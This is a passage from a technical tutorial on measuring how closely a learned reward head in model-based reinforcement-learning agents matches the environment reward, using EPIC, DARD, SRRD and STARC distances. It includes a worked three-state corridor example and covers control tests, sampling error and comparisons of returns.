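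DARD's scale depends more on coverage. When Wulfe and colleagues switched from random to expert data, the preference model's distance nearly halved in Bouncing Balls but almost quadrupled in Reacher. They attribute this sensitivity to DARD evaluating only transitions close to the coverage data. The order of the three learned rewards did not change in either environment, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the tests covered only three networks in two environments.

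### Sparse rewards

If the environment reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the share of goal states in the data has a large effect on the distance. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* relates the correlation in this case to the head's mean output on goal states, μ₁, and on other states, μ₀:

ρ = (σ_R / σ_R̂) · (μ₁ − μ₀),

where σ_R and σ_R̂ are the standard deviations of the true reward and of the head's output.

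Suppose the head is right on average, so that μ₁ = 1 and μ₀ = 0, but its predictions have noise with standard deviation 0.1 on every state. If goal states make up a share p of the data, then σ_R = √(p(1 − p)) and σ_R̂ = √(p(1 − p) + 0.01). The distance is 0.10 when half the states are goals, 0.38 when 1 in 100 are, and 0.59 when 1 in 1,000 are. The head is equally accurate in all three cases, so distances from datasets with different shares of rewarded transitions are not comparable.

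A sample may also contain no rewards, which leaves the correlation undefined. If each transition has a reward with probability p, a sample of n independent transitions contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When one transition in 1,000 has a reward, that probability is 37% for a sample of 1,000 and 1.7% for one of 4,096. Dreamer 4 obtains diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes at 20 actions per second. If each success gives one reward, about one transition in 10 million has a diamond reward, and a sample of 32,768 would contain one only 0.3% of the time.

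In their study of sample size, Wulfe and colleagues avoided the problem in Bouncing Balls by using expert data. Another solution is to sample rewarded transitions more often, then weight every transition by its original probability divided by its sampling probability. The weighted correlation gives an estimate of the distance under the original distribution. Transitions with high predicted rewards are also worth oversampling, because they include the head's false positives. Weighting can't help if the log contains no rewarded transitions.

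### Transition sparsity

Nyanhongo and colleagues describe a different kind of sparsity, transition sparsity, in which a sample contains only a minority of the triples (s, a, s') that its states and actions could form. In the 10 × 10 grid, single steps produce fewer than 400 of the 40,000 possible triples.

Transition sparsity occurs when the agent has not yet tried some possible transitions or when some transitions are impossible. More data helps only in the first case, but in both cases the log lacks rewards needed to compute EPIC's averages.

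### The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance

Nyanhongo and colleagues designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for such logs. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The state sets are:

- S₁ contains states that follow s', and S₂ contains non-terminal states that follow s.
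- S₃ contains the start states of all sampled transitions, and S₄ contains the states that follow them.
- S₅ contains states that follow S₁, and S₆ contains states that follow S₂.

The first three averages resemble EPIC's, but they use next states that really occur. With those terms alone, shaping with potential Φ would leave

γ²E[Φ(S₁)] − γ²E[Φ(S₄)] + γE[Φ(S₃)] − γE[Φ(S₂)].

Each of the four extra terms cancels one of these potential terms. The term γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) contributes −γ²Φ(S₁) and γ³Φ(S₅), and the −γ²Φ(S₁) cancels the first. The term −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) cancels the second and also removes γ³Φ(S₅). The other two extra terms work in the same way. Only the last two averages combine states that may not follow each other. The final step again computes the Pearson distance.

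Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the shaping that remains when rewards are missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The bounds are M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that the two rewards are equivalent, that both samples contain the same transitions, and that the averages over real next states are missing almost no transitions.

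This support is weaker than it appears. In the worst case, the bound on the leftover shaping is 2M for all three methods. The results differ only because the proof divides by Z times the number of terms left in each formula (six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC). Adding terms to a formula would improve its bound even if the terms removed no shaping. The authors caution that the order may not hold in practice.

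A stronger argument follows from the form itself. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and no episode ends, SRRD only adds shaping to the original reward, which is not true of DARD. When both rewards depend only on the state reached, most terms cancel and leave

r(s') + γE[r(S₁)] − E[r(S₂)],

apart from a constant. In the throwing game, where DARD gave a distance of 0 to a head that punished hits, the SRRD distance is 0.99 with equal weight on all possible transitions. SRRD does not remove S'-redistribution, however. For the perfect MuZero-type head in the 10 × 10 grid, its distance is 0.22, between DARD's 0.16 and EPIC's 0.34.

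Nyanhongo and colleagues compared rewards with shaped copies of themselves, so the true distance was 0. They ran 200 trials per setting in 20 × 20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls. SRRD approached 0 with fewer episodes than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the sample contained less than 10% of all triples even after 2,000 episodes, and EPIC did little better than the raw correlation.

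When used to identify agents from their trajectories, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of environment and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. Its accuracy was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than EPIC's. Adding noise of up to five times the largest reward eliminated SRRD's advantage in removing shaping, so SRRD helps most when shaping is the main difference between two rewards.

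SRRD's absolute values can still be badly wrong. In a 15 × 15 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared two shaped samples of the same reward. The distance should have been 0, but SRRD gave about 0.58 even when the data included every feasible transition. Across different sampling policies, SRRD ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, and EPIC and DARD ranged from 0.63 to 0.70. On their own, distances this large would suggest that the rewards were almost unrelated.

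A reward head can be queried on any transition, but the environment reward may be known only for the transitions in the log. If the head's averages include transitions that the environment reward's averages lack, the two canonical forms use different distributions, and even a perfect head can have a positive distance from the environment reward. Both canonical forms therefore have to average over only the logged transitions.

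SRRD can then help if the log returns to the same states often, as in a small grid. In a log of images or continuous states, it fails for the same reason as DARD. Let s, s', s'' be consecutive states that each occur only once. S₂ then contains only s', and S₁ and S₆ contain only s''. If each average divides by the number of known rewards, which Nyanhongo and colleagues found generally more accurate for sparse data, everything cancels except

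γR(s', a', s'') − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)].

The first term is the next recorded reward times γ, and the second is a constant. SRRD is then the Pearson distance between raw rewards one step later, with all the shaping still included. Grouping similar states creates repeated visits, and Nyanhongo and colleagues do this for complex environments such as StarCraft II. But grouping states with different rewards introduces a new error. VAL is a better choice for this kind of log because it doesn't need repeated visits.

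If the environment's reward code and a simulator are available, no rewards are missing, so the original reason for using SRRD no longer applies. SRRD may still be useful for Dreamer-type heads, since the short formula above needs only ordinary next states and avoids DARD's failure in the throwing game. For other heads, SRRD can take up to about 69 billion reward queries with batches of 4,096, compared with 17 million for EPIC.

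### Reporting coverage

Since no single source covers every error, a report should give the distance under at least two distributions:

1. Choose one distribution close to the agent's current use of the head, such as the trained policy's transitions or the planner's candidates. Choose a broader one as well, such as episodes that switch between the trained policy and a random one. Add expert data if they exist.
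2. Use episodes that were not in the head's training data.
3. Keep D_S and D_A, the transition model or π the same in every run, so that only the coverage distribution changes.
4. For each distribution, record the share of rewarded transitions and count visits to each important kind of state, such as task stages and failures. Include the kinds with no visits.
5. Report the distances separately, because a pooled value depends on the mixing proportions.

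For the foraging robot, the report would give an EPIC distance of 0 on the trained agent's episodes, which never reach the far patch, and 0.77 on random episodes, in which 1% of transitions reach it. Readers can see from the zero count for the far patch that the distance of 0 provides no evidence about the head's predictions there.

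## A worked comparison in a three-state corridor

A corridor with three states is small enough that we can compute every distance by hand. States 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, the agent can move left or right, and moving into a wall leaves it in place. The environment reward is 1 for arriving in state 3, including by staying there, and 0 otherwise. The discount is γ = 0.9, all averages weight states and actions equally, and the encoder maps each state to a different latent.

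The corridor has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 triples (s, a, s'), but only six are possible, one for each state-action pair. Of these six, only moving right from state 2 and moving right in state 3 have a reward of 1.

Like MuZero's reward head, Head A takes a latent and an action. It outputs 1 for moving right in states 2 and 3 and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on all six possible transitions. Head B takes the latents of s and s'. It outputs the environment reward on the 12 impossible triples and 0 on the six possible ones. The feasibility control of Wulfe and colleagues did the reverse, giving the correct reward on possible transitions and noise on impossible ones.

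A policy trained on head A always moves right, which is optimal and has an average environment return of 9.67 over the three starting states. Head B gives every policy the same return, so training on it could just as well produce an agent that always moves left and gets an environment return of 0. A good distance should therefore be near 0 for A and large for B.

| Distance from the environment reward | Head A | Head B |
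|---|---|---|
| EPIC, all 18 triples | 0.620 | 0.373 |
| EPIC, six possible transitions | 0.266 | 0.692 |
| DARD, six possible transitions | 0.153 | 0.846 |
| STARC with VAL and L2 norms (scale 0 to 2) | 0 | 1 |

The next table gives the canonicalised rewards on the six possible transitions. The direction of each move follows from its two states.

| Canonical form | Reward | 1→1 | 1→2 | 2→1 | 2→3 | 3→2 | 3→3 |
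|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Environment, head A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | Head B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC | Environment | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| EPIC | Head A | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.80 | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| EPIC | Head B | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| DARD | Environment | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| DARD | Head A | −0.225 | 0.225 | −0.725 | 0.725 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
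| DARD | Head B | 0 | −0.225 | 0 | −0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| VAL | Environment, head A | −0.28 | 0.28 | −0.91 | 0.91 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| VAL | Head B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the correlation between two rows, we subtract each row's mean from its entries, add up the products of matching entries, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares.

### Why EPIC over all triples prefers the useless head

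EPIC's canonical form depends on m(x), the average reward for leaving x with a random action and landing in a random state. For the environment reward, m is 1/3 everywhere, because the random next state is state 3 with probability 1/3. For head A, m is 0 in state 1 and 1/2 in states 2 and 3. For head B, m is 1/3 in state 1 and 1/6 in states 2 and 3.

Over all 18 triples, the squares of the canonical environment reward sum to 4 and those of head A sum to 3.81. Their products sum to 0.9, so the correlation is 0.9/√(4 × 3.81) = 0.231 and the distance is 0.620. For head B, the squares sum to 2.69 and its products with the environment reward sum to 2.37, which gives a correlation of 0.72 and a distance of 0.373.

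Head B's raw output equals the environment reward on 16 of the 18 triples and head A's on only 10, which explains the result. The two triples that B gets wrong are the only ones through which an agent can earn reward, but this comparison gives each of them the same weight as a jump from state 1 to state 3.

The Pearson distances of the raw rewards over the same 18 triples are already in the wrong order, at 0.707 for A and 0.349 for B, so canonicalisation is not the main cause. DARD, which Skalse and colleagues define with this coverage, also gives the wrong order, with 0.612 for A and 0.398 for B.

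### Restricting EPIC to possible transitions

Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem in their 3 × 3 grid example. They weighted all state-action pairs equally and computed the next state from the dynamics, so the coverage distribution contained only possible transitions. In the corridor, the same method leaves the six transitions in the table's columns.

For head A, the products now sum to 1.3 and the squares to 1.72, while the environment reward's squares sum to 1.33. This gives a correlation of 0.858 and a distance of 0.266. Head B has a correlation of 0.043 and a distance of 0.692, so the distance now correctly ranks head A as closer to the environment reward.

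Head A still has a positive distance because the restriction changes only the last step of EPIC. The averages inside the canonical form still include jumps between any two states, where A and the environment reward differ. On possible transitions, the canonical form of A equals the environment's plus γm(s') − m(s) and a constant, where m is A's own average. The term γm(s') − m(s) is potential shaping that EPIC has added to a head that had none, and it lowers the correlation.

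Head B is constant on the six transitions, so a raw correlation would be undefined, which would immediately reveal the problem. EPIC again uses m, this time to turn the constant into a varying reward. That reward happens to be almost uncorrelated with the environment reward, which is why B gets 0.692. Code that looks for constant heads should therefore check the raw outputs on possible transitions.

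One can argue that the 0.266 is a real difference. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy when every move works. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a longer route to keep away from a large penalty. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, almost the same as head A's.

Head A would also go wrong in a slippery corridor, because it rewards attempting to reach state 3, while the environment rewards reaching it. But if each move went the wrong way one time in ten, head A's STARC distance would rise only from 0 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 2. Most of the EPIC distance here comes from jumps that slipping could not produce.

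### The term that keeps DARD above zero

For the environment reward, which depends only on the state reached, DARD subtracts the average reward over the states that the two actions lead to. That average is 0 from state 1 and 0.5 from states 2 and 3, which gives the environment's row in the table.

The calculation for head A uses all four terms. The first and third, A(s, a) − m(s), equal the environment's row. The other two add γ(m(s') − E[m(S')]), where S' is a state that can follow s. This equals −0.225, 0.225, −0.225, 0.225, 0 and 0 on the six transitions. The products of corresponding entries in the two rows sum to 1.225, and the squares sum to 1.6525 for A and 1 for the environment. The correlation is therefore 0.953 and the distance is 0.153.

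The cause is DARD's last term, γR(S', A, S''), in which S'' is drawn from the states that can follow s', rather than S'. For the move from 2 to 3, S' is 1 or 3 and S'' is 2 or 3, so the term averages over four triples. One of them is an impossible transition, a move right from state 1 that lands in state 3. The environment reward for it is 1, and head A outputs 0. The environment's average is therefore 0.5 and head A's is 0.25, and γ times the difference is the 0.225 in the table.

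Over the six transitions, the last term uses 24 triples, of which 8 are impossible. The two rewards disagree on four of the impossible triples, and these four produce the whole distance. If S'' followed S' instead, every triple would be possible and head A's distance would be 0, but shaping would no longer cancel.

Wulfe and colleagues write the same letter A for the random action in every term of the definition, which leaves the action in the last term ambiguous. Their sampling formula shows that it is the action that led from s' to S''. Reusing the action that led to S' would change head A's distance to 0.182.

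Head B outputs 0 on all possible transitions, so only the last term can contribute. The only triple in that term where B is not 0 is the leap from 1 to 3, which occurs in two of the six columns, as one of four triples each time. The correlation is −0.433 and the distance is 0.846.

Head B rates all policies equally, although its DARD distance of 0.846 is above 0.71, which would suggest that it runs opposite to the environment reward. This distance depends entirely on the sign of B's output for that one leap. Any positive output gives 0.846, any negative output gives 0.532, and an output of 0 leaves the distance undefined. DARD orders the two heads correctly here, but the size of B's distance has no meaning.

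### STARC

VAL needs the value function of a fixed policy, here the one that moves left or right with equal probability. The expected reward per step is 0 in state 1 and 0.5 in the other two, so the values satisfy

V(1) = 0.45 V(1) + 0.45 V(2)

V(2) = 0.5 + 0.45 V(1) + 0.45 V(3)

V(3) = 0.5 + 0.45 V(2) + 0.45 V(3)

The solution is V = (2.82, 3.45, 3.73). For the move from state 1 to state 2, the canonical reward is 0 + 0.9 × 3.45 − 2.82 = 0.28. VAL thus assigns a positive canonical reward to a step that has zero environment reward but brings the agent closer to state 3. Under EPIC and DARD, the environment's canonical reward is the same for both moves from state 1.

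Head A gives the same expected reward as the environment for every state and action, so the two rewards have the same canonical form and the distance between them is 0.

Head B has an expected reward of 0 for every state and action, so its value function and canonical reward are also 0. The environment's canonical reward has a norm of 1.61 over the six transitions, which normalisation scales to 1, so its distance from head B's zero reward is 1. On the halved scale this distance is 0.5, and a report should label it as the value that any constant head gets.

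### Shaping

Neither head contains any shaping, so the example has not yet tested whether canonicalisation removes shaping. Correlating the raw rewards over the six possible transitions would have been enough to give head A a distance of 0 and identify head B as constant.

Suppose the designers trained head A on a shaped copy of the environment reward, with potentials 0, 1 and 2 for the three states. Each action in the corridor has one outcome, so the head can learn this copy perfectly. Its outputs are 0, 0.9, −1, 1.8, −1.1 and 0.8, in the order of the table. The distances between these outputs and the unshaped environment reward over the six transitions are as follows.

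| Comparison | Distance of the shaped head |
|---|---|
| Raw Pearson | 0.374 |
| EPIC | 0.375 |
| DARD | 0.191 |
| STARC with VAL | 0 |

EPIC does not reduce the difference between the head and the environment reward, because its averages cannot cancel shaping in a head that doesn't take the next state as input. DARD removes part of the difference and VAL removes all of it. For heads of this type, this comparison is stronger evidence for STARC than the comparison of A with B, where DARD also got the order right.

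### Merging states

So far the encoder has given each of the three states its own latent. If it gives states 2 and 3 the same latent, head A's outputs can stay correct, because both states have a reward of 0 for left and 1 for right. All its distances therefore stay the same. But the agent's latent dynamics can no longer determine where a left move leads, since it leads from state 2 to state 1 and from state 3 to state 2. This does no harm in this corridor, where the best policy never moves left.

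If the encoder instead merges states 1 and 2, the head can output only one number for moving right in either state, although the correct reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. With equal weights, 0.5 minimizes squared error. The outputs on the six transitions are then 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, and their correlation with the environment reward is 0.791. The plain Pearson distance is 0.324, which is also the lowest possible for an encoder that explains 62.5% of the reward's variance.

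Always moving right remains the best policy under this head. However, going back and forth between states 1 and 2, starting in state 1, has a return of 2.63 under the head and 0 under the environment reward. The STARC distance is 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Which merger does damage depends on the head's inputs. If a head scores only the latent reached, and not the previous one, merging states 1 and 2 does no harm, because the reward for arriving in either is 0. Merging 2 and 3 forces the head to output 0.5 for both, and its plain Pearson distance is 0.5. The head then ranks staying in state 3 equal to going back and forth between 3 and 2, although their true returns from state 3 are 10 and 4.74. An encoder that passes this test with a MuZero-type head could therefore fail it with another type.

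### What three states leave out

Impossible triples make up two thirds of all triples in this corridor, but at least 99% in the 10 × 10 grid that Nyanhongo and colleagues describe. In a corridor of 100 states with the same rule, EPIC over all triples gives head B a distance of 0.05 and head A a distance of 0.52, so the useless head B looks nearly perfect. Head A's DARD distance over possible transitions stays at 0.153 for any corridor length, because all the nonzero values lie near the rewarded end.

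Head B is also contrived, because a network that outputs 0 on every transition in its training data is unlikely to learn the right reward for other transitions. The example proves that EPIC can rank a useless head above a perfect one, but it doesn't show how often this happens with trained networks, whose errors on impossible triples don't follow such a simple rule.

The numbers above are exact, with no sampling error and a value function computed from three linear equations. STARC benefits most from this, since errors in the estimated values badly distorted its distances in Reacher. The corridor is also deterministic, so it doesn't test how many next states must be sampled to average out a random reward. STARC gives the correct distance of 0 for head A here, while DARD is off by 0.153. With a real agent, the error from estimating values for STARC could easily be larger than that.

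## Checking the measurement and deciding what it shows

A distance of 0.3 can come from a poor reward head, a bug in the code or too small a sample. Running the same code on pairs of rewards whose distance is known helps tell these apart.

### Controls with known answers

The simplest controls replace the head with another function. That function should go through the same steps as the head, including aligning outputs with time steps and inverting output transforms. Passing one list of rewards to the distance function twice would skip the steps where most mistakes happen. The expected distances below are on the scale from 0 to 1.

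| Replacement for the head | Expected distance | Likely cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 0 | Different samples for the two rewards, or a shift of one time step |
| Environment reward plus random shaping | 0 | Wrong discount, wrong treatment of terminal states or, for STARC, errors in the value functions |
| Negative of the environment reward | 1 | Clipping or another nonlinear step or, for STARC, errors in the value functions |
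| Environment reward plus noise | Rises with the noise along a known curve | Canonicalisation removes too much or too little |
| Perfect head with the same inputs | 0 for STARC, often more for EPIC and DARD | For STARC, too few next states or value errors |
| Untrained heads | Scattered around 0.71 | Reward values leak into the head's outputs |

Gleave and colleagues measured EPIC distances of 0.00004 to 0.00006 between the true Point Maze reward and itself. Rounding can explain distances this small, but not one of 0.01. EPIC takes a square root, which magnifies small errors, so a correlation only 10⁻⁷ below 1 gives a distance of 0.0002.

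If the code skips canonicalisation, the environment reward still has a distance of 0 from itself and 1 from its negative. The mistake shows up only with the shaped copy, and only if the potential is large enough to push the raw Pearson distance well above 0. In a task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues measured EPIC distances below 0.001 between equivalent rewards. STARC distances between equivalent rewards can be much further from 0, such as the 0.45 measured for a shaped copy in Reacher.

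The shaping should use the discount from the agent's configuration. If the shaping uses γ but EPIC's canonical form uses γ₂, the invariance proof no longer cancels the shaping completely and leaves (γ − γ₂)Φ(s') plus a constant. With discounts of 0.997 and 0.99, a potential with standard deviation 10 leaves a term with standard deviation 0.07. For a sparse reward with standard deviation 0.1, that term raises the distance from 0 to about 0.30. The term is proportional to the potential, so a rise in the distance when the potential is doubled confirms this kind of error.

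Comparing the environment reward with noisy copies of itself tests whether the distance responds to real errors. Wulfe and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the environment reward and increased it in steps. If the noise has c times the standard deviation of the canonical environment reward, the correlation under EPIC should be about 1/√(1 + c²), because averaging over large batches removes the noise from the other terms of the canonical reward. The distance should therefore be about 0.05 for c = 0.1, 0.23 for c = 0.5 and 0.38 for c = 1.

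A perfect MuZero-type head outputs the environment's expected reward for each state and action. Its distance from the environment reward measures how much of the trained head's distance comes from not having the next state as input. All three distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the perfect head is 0.34 from the environment reward and the trained head is 0.05 from the perfect one, the trained head is between 0.29 and 0.39 from the environment reward. If its measured distance were 0.36, most of that would be due to the missing next state.

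An untrained head is a random function of the latents. Flipping the sign of its last layer negates its outputs, and both versions are equally likely if the initial weights are symmetric around zero. Its correlation with the environment reward is therefore zero on average, but individual heads can have correlations far from zero if the data contain few distinct kinds of transition. If twenty untrained heads have distances from 0.55 to 0.85, a trained head's distance of 0.60 could be due to chance. If the last layer starts at zero, the untrained head's output is constant and its Pearson distance is undefined.

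### Repeated runs

Wulfe and colleagues' study of sample size is a good example of how to measure sampling error. For each sample size, they drew 100 datasets from a pool of 500,000 transitions in Bouncing Balls and a million in Reacher, computed the distance on each dataset, and reported a 95% confidence interval for the mean. Adding more noise to the reward widened the intervals, so the sampling error for a good head doesn't apply to a bad one.

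An interval for the mean of 100 runs is about ten times narrower than the range in which a single run will fall. Someone who computes the distance once should report the wider range. Plotting the average distance against the sample size also helps. If the average still falls as the sample grows, noise is inflating it, which a narrow interval would not reveal. Neighbouring time steps are alike, so subsamples should consist of whole episodes.

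Subsampling one dataset doesn't capture differences between training runs. Gleave and colleagues used seeds to draw different subsamples, but Wulfe and colleagues repeated data collection, reward training and evaluation with each of five seeds. Across those five runs, the regression model's EPIC distance in Reacher had a mean of 0.182 and a standard error of 0.011, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.024 between runs. Its DARD distance varied less, with a mean of 0.050 and a standard deviation of about 0.005. Sampling error is enough when the claim is about one saved head, but supporting a claim about a training method requires training several heads.

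### Finding the cause of a large distance

If the controls pass and the distance is still large, the next step is to change one part of the measurement at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Increase the number of transitions and the batch sizes | The distance moves, or repeated runs disagree |
| Merged states | Predict the reward from the head's inputs with a flexible regression | The floor is close to the measured distance |
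| Impossible queries | Take the averages in the canonical form from the environment reward | The distance falls sharply |
| Transition-model error | Repeat DARD with the simulator or a second model | The distance changes by more than the sampling error |
| Value-function error | Measure a shaped copy with the same STARC settings | The copy's distance is close to the head's |
| Head error | Train only the head for longer, with the encoder frozen | The distance falls towards the floor |

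The test for impossible queries extends the feasibility control of Wulfe and colleagues. When the recorded reward in EPIC's canonical form comes from the environment and the averages come from the head, the averages must cause any distance from the environment reward. Swapping the two sources isolates the head's errors on recorded transitions. For head A in the corridor, over possible transitions, the first distance is 0.266 and the second is 0, so the averages cause the whole distance. For DARD, only the last term needs swapping. The test requires the head to be on the same scale as the environment reward. It also doesn't work if the head contains shaping, because neither mixture of the two rewards cancels it.

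Once impossible queries and model errors are ruled out, we can find where the head is wrong by breaking the distance down by transition. Let x and y be the canonical environment reward and the canonical head reward for one transition, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the sample. The average of (x − y)² is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D², where D is the Pearson distance. Each of the N transitions therefore contributes (x − y)²/(4N) to D², and we can add up these contributions for each kind of state.

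For the foraging robot under the random policy, D is 0.77. The far patch accounts for 93% of D², although only 1% of transitions lead there. The near patch accounts for 7%, even though the head's prediction there is correct, because the error at the far patch changes the scale of the whole list. The largest contributions are therefore a good place to look for errors, but small ones may be side effects of errors elsewhere.

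Everything above concerns encoded latents. If the reward head does well on them but the agent does badly, the next step is to run the paired test on imagined latents.

### Comparing returns

No distance gives the return that the agent will lose, so a test of behaviour should accompany the measurement. The direct test is to train one policy on the head and another on the environment reward, with the same algorithm, training budget and seeds, and score both by the environment reward. If the agent plans, its planner can use each reward in turn. The difference in return is how much the agent loses in practice by using the head.

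The result also depends on how well training works. A policy trained on a correct head can fail because it never finds the reward, and a policy trained on a shaped head can do better than one trained on the environment reward, as in Bouncing Balls. The experiment therefore needs a policy trained on the environment reward for comparison. If that policy fails too, the experiment provides no evidence about the head.

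Whether the policy starts from scratch also matters. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* compares the sampler, which is the policy that learns alongside the reward, with relearners, which are new policies trained on the frozen reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving the sampler more training between rounds of reward learning raised its return but lowered the relearners'. With the most training between rounds, the reward model's data came mostly from good behaviour, so the model probably gave poor guidance to a policy that was still bad.

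The same study used a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent is rewarded for staying in one half. With a single reward network, some relearners earned almost nothing because the network gave high rewards to rarely visited cells in the other half. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. One can run a similar test on a Dreamer-type agent by training a new policy in imagination while keeping the world model and reward head frozen.

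In the study's third experiment, the agent started in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and earned a reward of 10 in another. The EPIC distance rose after 400,000 training steps, but the relearners' performance did not clearly suffer. According to the study, this may be because the sampler in such a small environment either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for gradual decline.

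Another possible explanation is that the distance includes errors in ranking mediocre policies, which don't affect the return of a well-trained policy. Suppose one of 100 cells gives a reward of 10 per step, the others give 0, and a learned reward adds noise with standard deviation 1 to every cell. With equal weight on all cells, the EPIC distance is 0.38, but going to the rewarding cell and staying there is still by far the best plan under the learned reward.

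In other experiments, the EPIC distance and the regret agreed better. Gleave and colleagues found that the two rose and fell together while reward models were training in Point Maze. They also trained new policies in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Policies trained on the regression and preference models, which had small EPIC distances in the first maze, had returns of −6.3 and −5.0 in the second, close to the −6.6 for the true reward. Policies trained on the two AIRL models, which had large distances, had returns of −22.7 and −29.0.

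These rewards ranged from very good to useless, which makes agreement easier to find. In the small grid, however, all the rewards were good enough to reach the goal. The later comparison of automated reward design, from 2026, is no more encouraging about fine distinctions between rewards. Even a small distance can come with a large loss, as the preference model in Reacher showed.

To test behaviour with less compute and no training, one can collect a set of policies, such as old checkpoints, run each in the environment, and compare their average returns under the head and under the environment reward. All policies should start from the same states. Gleave and colleagues show that correlating the returns of single episodes fails when the starting state varies, because shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each return and a large enough potential can move the correlation to any value. The test covers only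 the policies in the set, so it can miss a behaviour that none of them produces.

If the distance is small but the return is poor, that suggests a fault in policy training, the dynamics or the value estimates, or a region that the coverage distribution misses. If the distance is large but the return is good, that suggests impossible queries, or errors that don't affect the policies the agent ends up with. In that case, the head may still fail when the agent changes its policy or meets new starting states.

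### Errors outside the reward head

A reward head can match the environment reward exactly, and so be at distance 0 from it, while the agent's dynamics model is wrong. In the two-room environment, suppose the dynamics model swaps the two actions in room A, so it predicts that staying leads to B. A policy trained in imagination learns to stay because the imagined reward is 1 per step, but in the real environment it remains in A and gets a return of 0.

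Timor and colleagues give a bound that separates the two kinds of error. For deterministic dynamics, the difference between a policy's real and imagined return is at most

ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors of the reward and dynamics models. L_f, L_r and L_π limit how steeply the dynamics, the reward and the policy change with their inputs. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = L_π = 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 180. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, and a perfect reward head would lower it only to 1.8.

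The bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, which is a strong condition. In an environment where differences between states persist, L_f is at least 1. At a discount of 0.997, L_π would then have to be below about 0.003, so the policy could hardly react to the state.

Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 150 synthetic problems and 375 control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 286 on the synthetic problems and 29 on the control problems. But in the worst case of each set, the actual error was at least 99.9% of the bound, so dividing the bound by a typical ratio could underestimate the error.

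A reward distance can't replace ε_rew in this formula, because ε_rew is not invariant to shaping. The shaped head in the two rooms has an ε_rew of 10, which makes the reward term 100, even though the head is equivalent to the environment reward. The bound is mainly useful here for showing that the dynamics can account for most of the error, however good the head is.

Timor and colleagues also derived a formula for dividing a data budget between the two models. On the linear control problems, worst-case values of L_f and L_r made its predicted ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples about 2,000 times too large. On problems with other value functions, sensitivities measured by perturbing the models reduced the typical error to about 5%. Measuring sensitivity directly is also the better approach for a reward head, and four training runs can do it:

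| Reward | Dynamics | Effect relative to the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | Simulator | Reference |
| Reward head | Simulator | Cost of the head |
| Environment reward, from decoded states | Agent's dynamics | Cost of the dynamics and decoder |
| Reward head | Agent's dynamics | Cost of both together |

Value estimates are another source of error. Many agents imagine only a short rollout and add a learned estimate of all later rewards. With a constant reward, a 15-step rollout and a discount of 0.997, that estimate makes up 0.997¹⁵, or about 96%, of the total return. An inaccurate value network can therefore lead to a bad policy even if the reward head and the dynamics are right. To test the value network separately, one can compare its estimates with the discounted sum of the rewards that the head assigns along long rollouts.

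### When the distance becomes the training objective

A small distance is useful evidence that the head matches the environment reward when the head was trained on an objective other than the distance, such as reward prediction. If training minimises the distance itself, a small value on the training data shows mainly that the optimiser worked. The head can still be wrong on transitions that the coverage distribution omits, because errors there don't raise the loss.

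Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, used EPIC in this way and believed they were the first to do so. Before it gets a task, their agent learns many skills, each with its own identifying vector and learned reward. For a new task, the method searches for the vector whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task reward, without trying any skills in the environment.

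In a block-pushing task, the best version of this search selected skills with an average return of 80.2, against 74.3 for trying ten random skills in the environment. In an ablation, matching rewards by EPIC gave a return of 21.0, against 8.7 for absolute error and 7.9 for squared error. The higher return is the evidence that EPIC was the better objective here, not the small EPIC distance. On one of the longer tasks with obstacles, the same search had a return of 49.0, against 65.5 for environment trials, although the results varied widely between seeds.

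*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* describes REDS, which trains a whole reward network to score robot videos by reducing its EPIC distance from labels for the current subtask. A whole network has more room to overfit than a reward head. The paper warns that training on this loss alone can lead to overfitting and doesn't capture progress within a subtask. REDS therefore adds a loss that favours higher rewards later in a demonstration and includes unsuccessful attempts in the training data.

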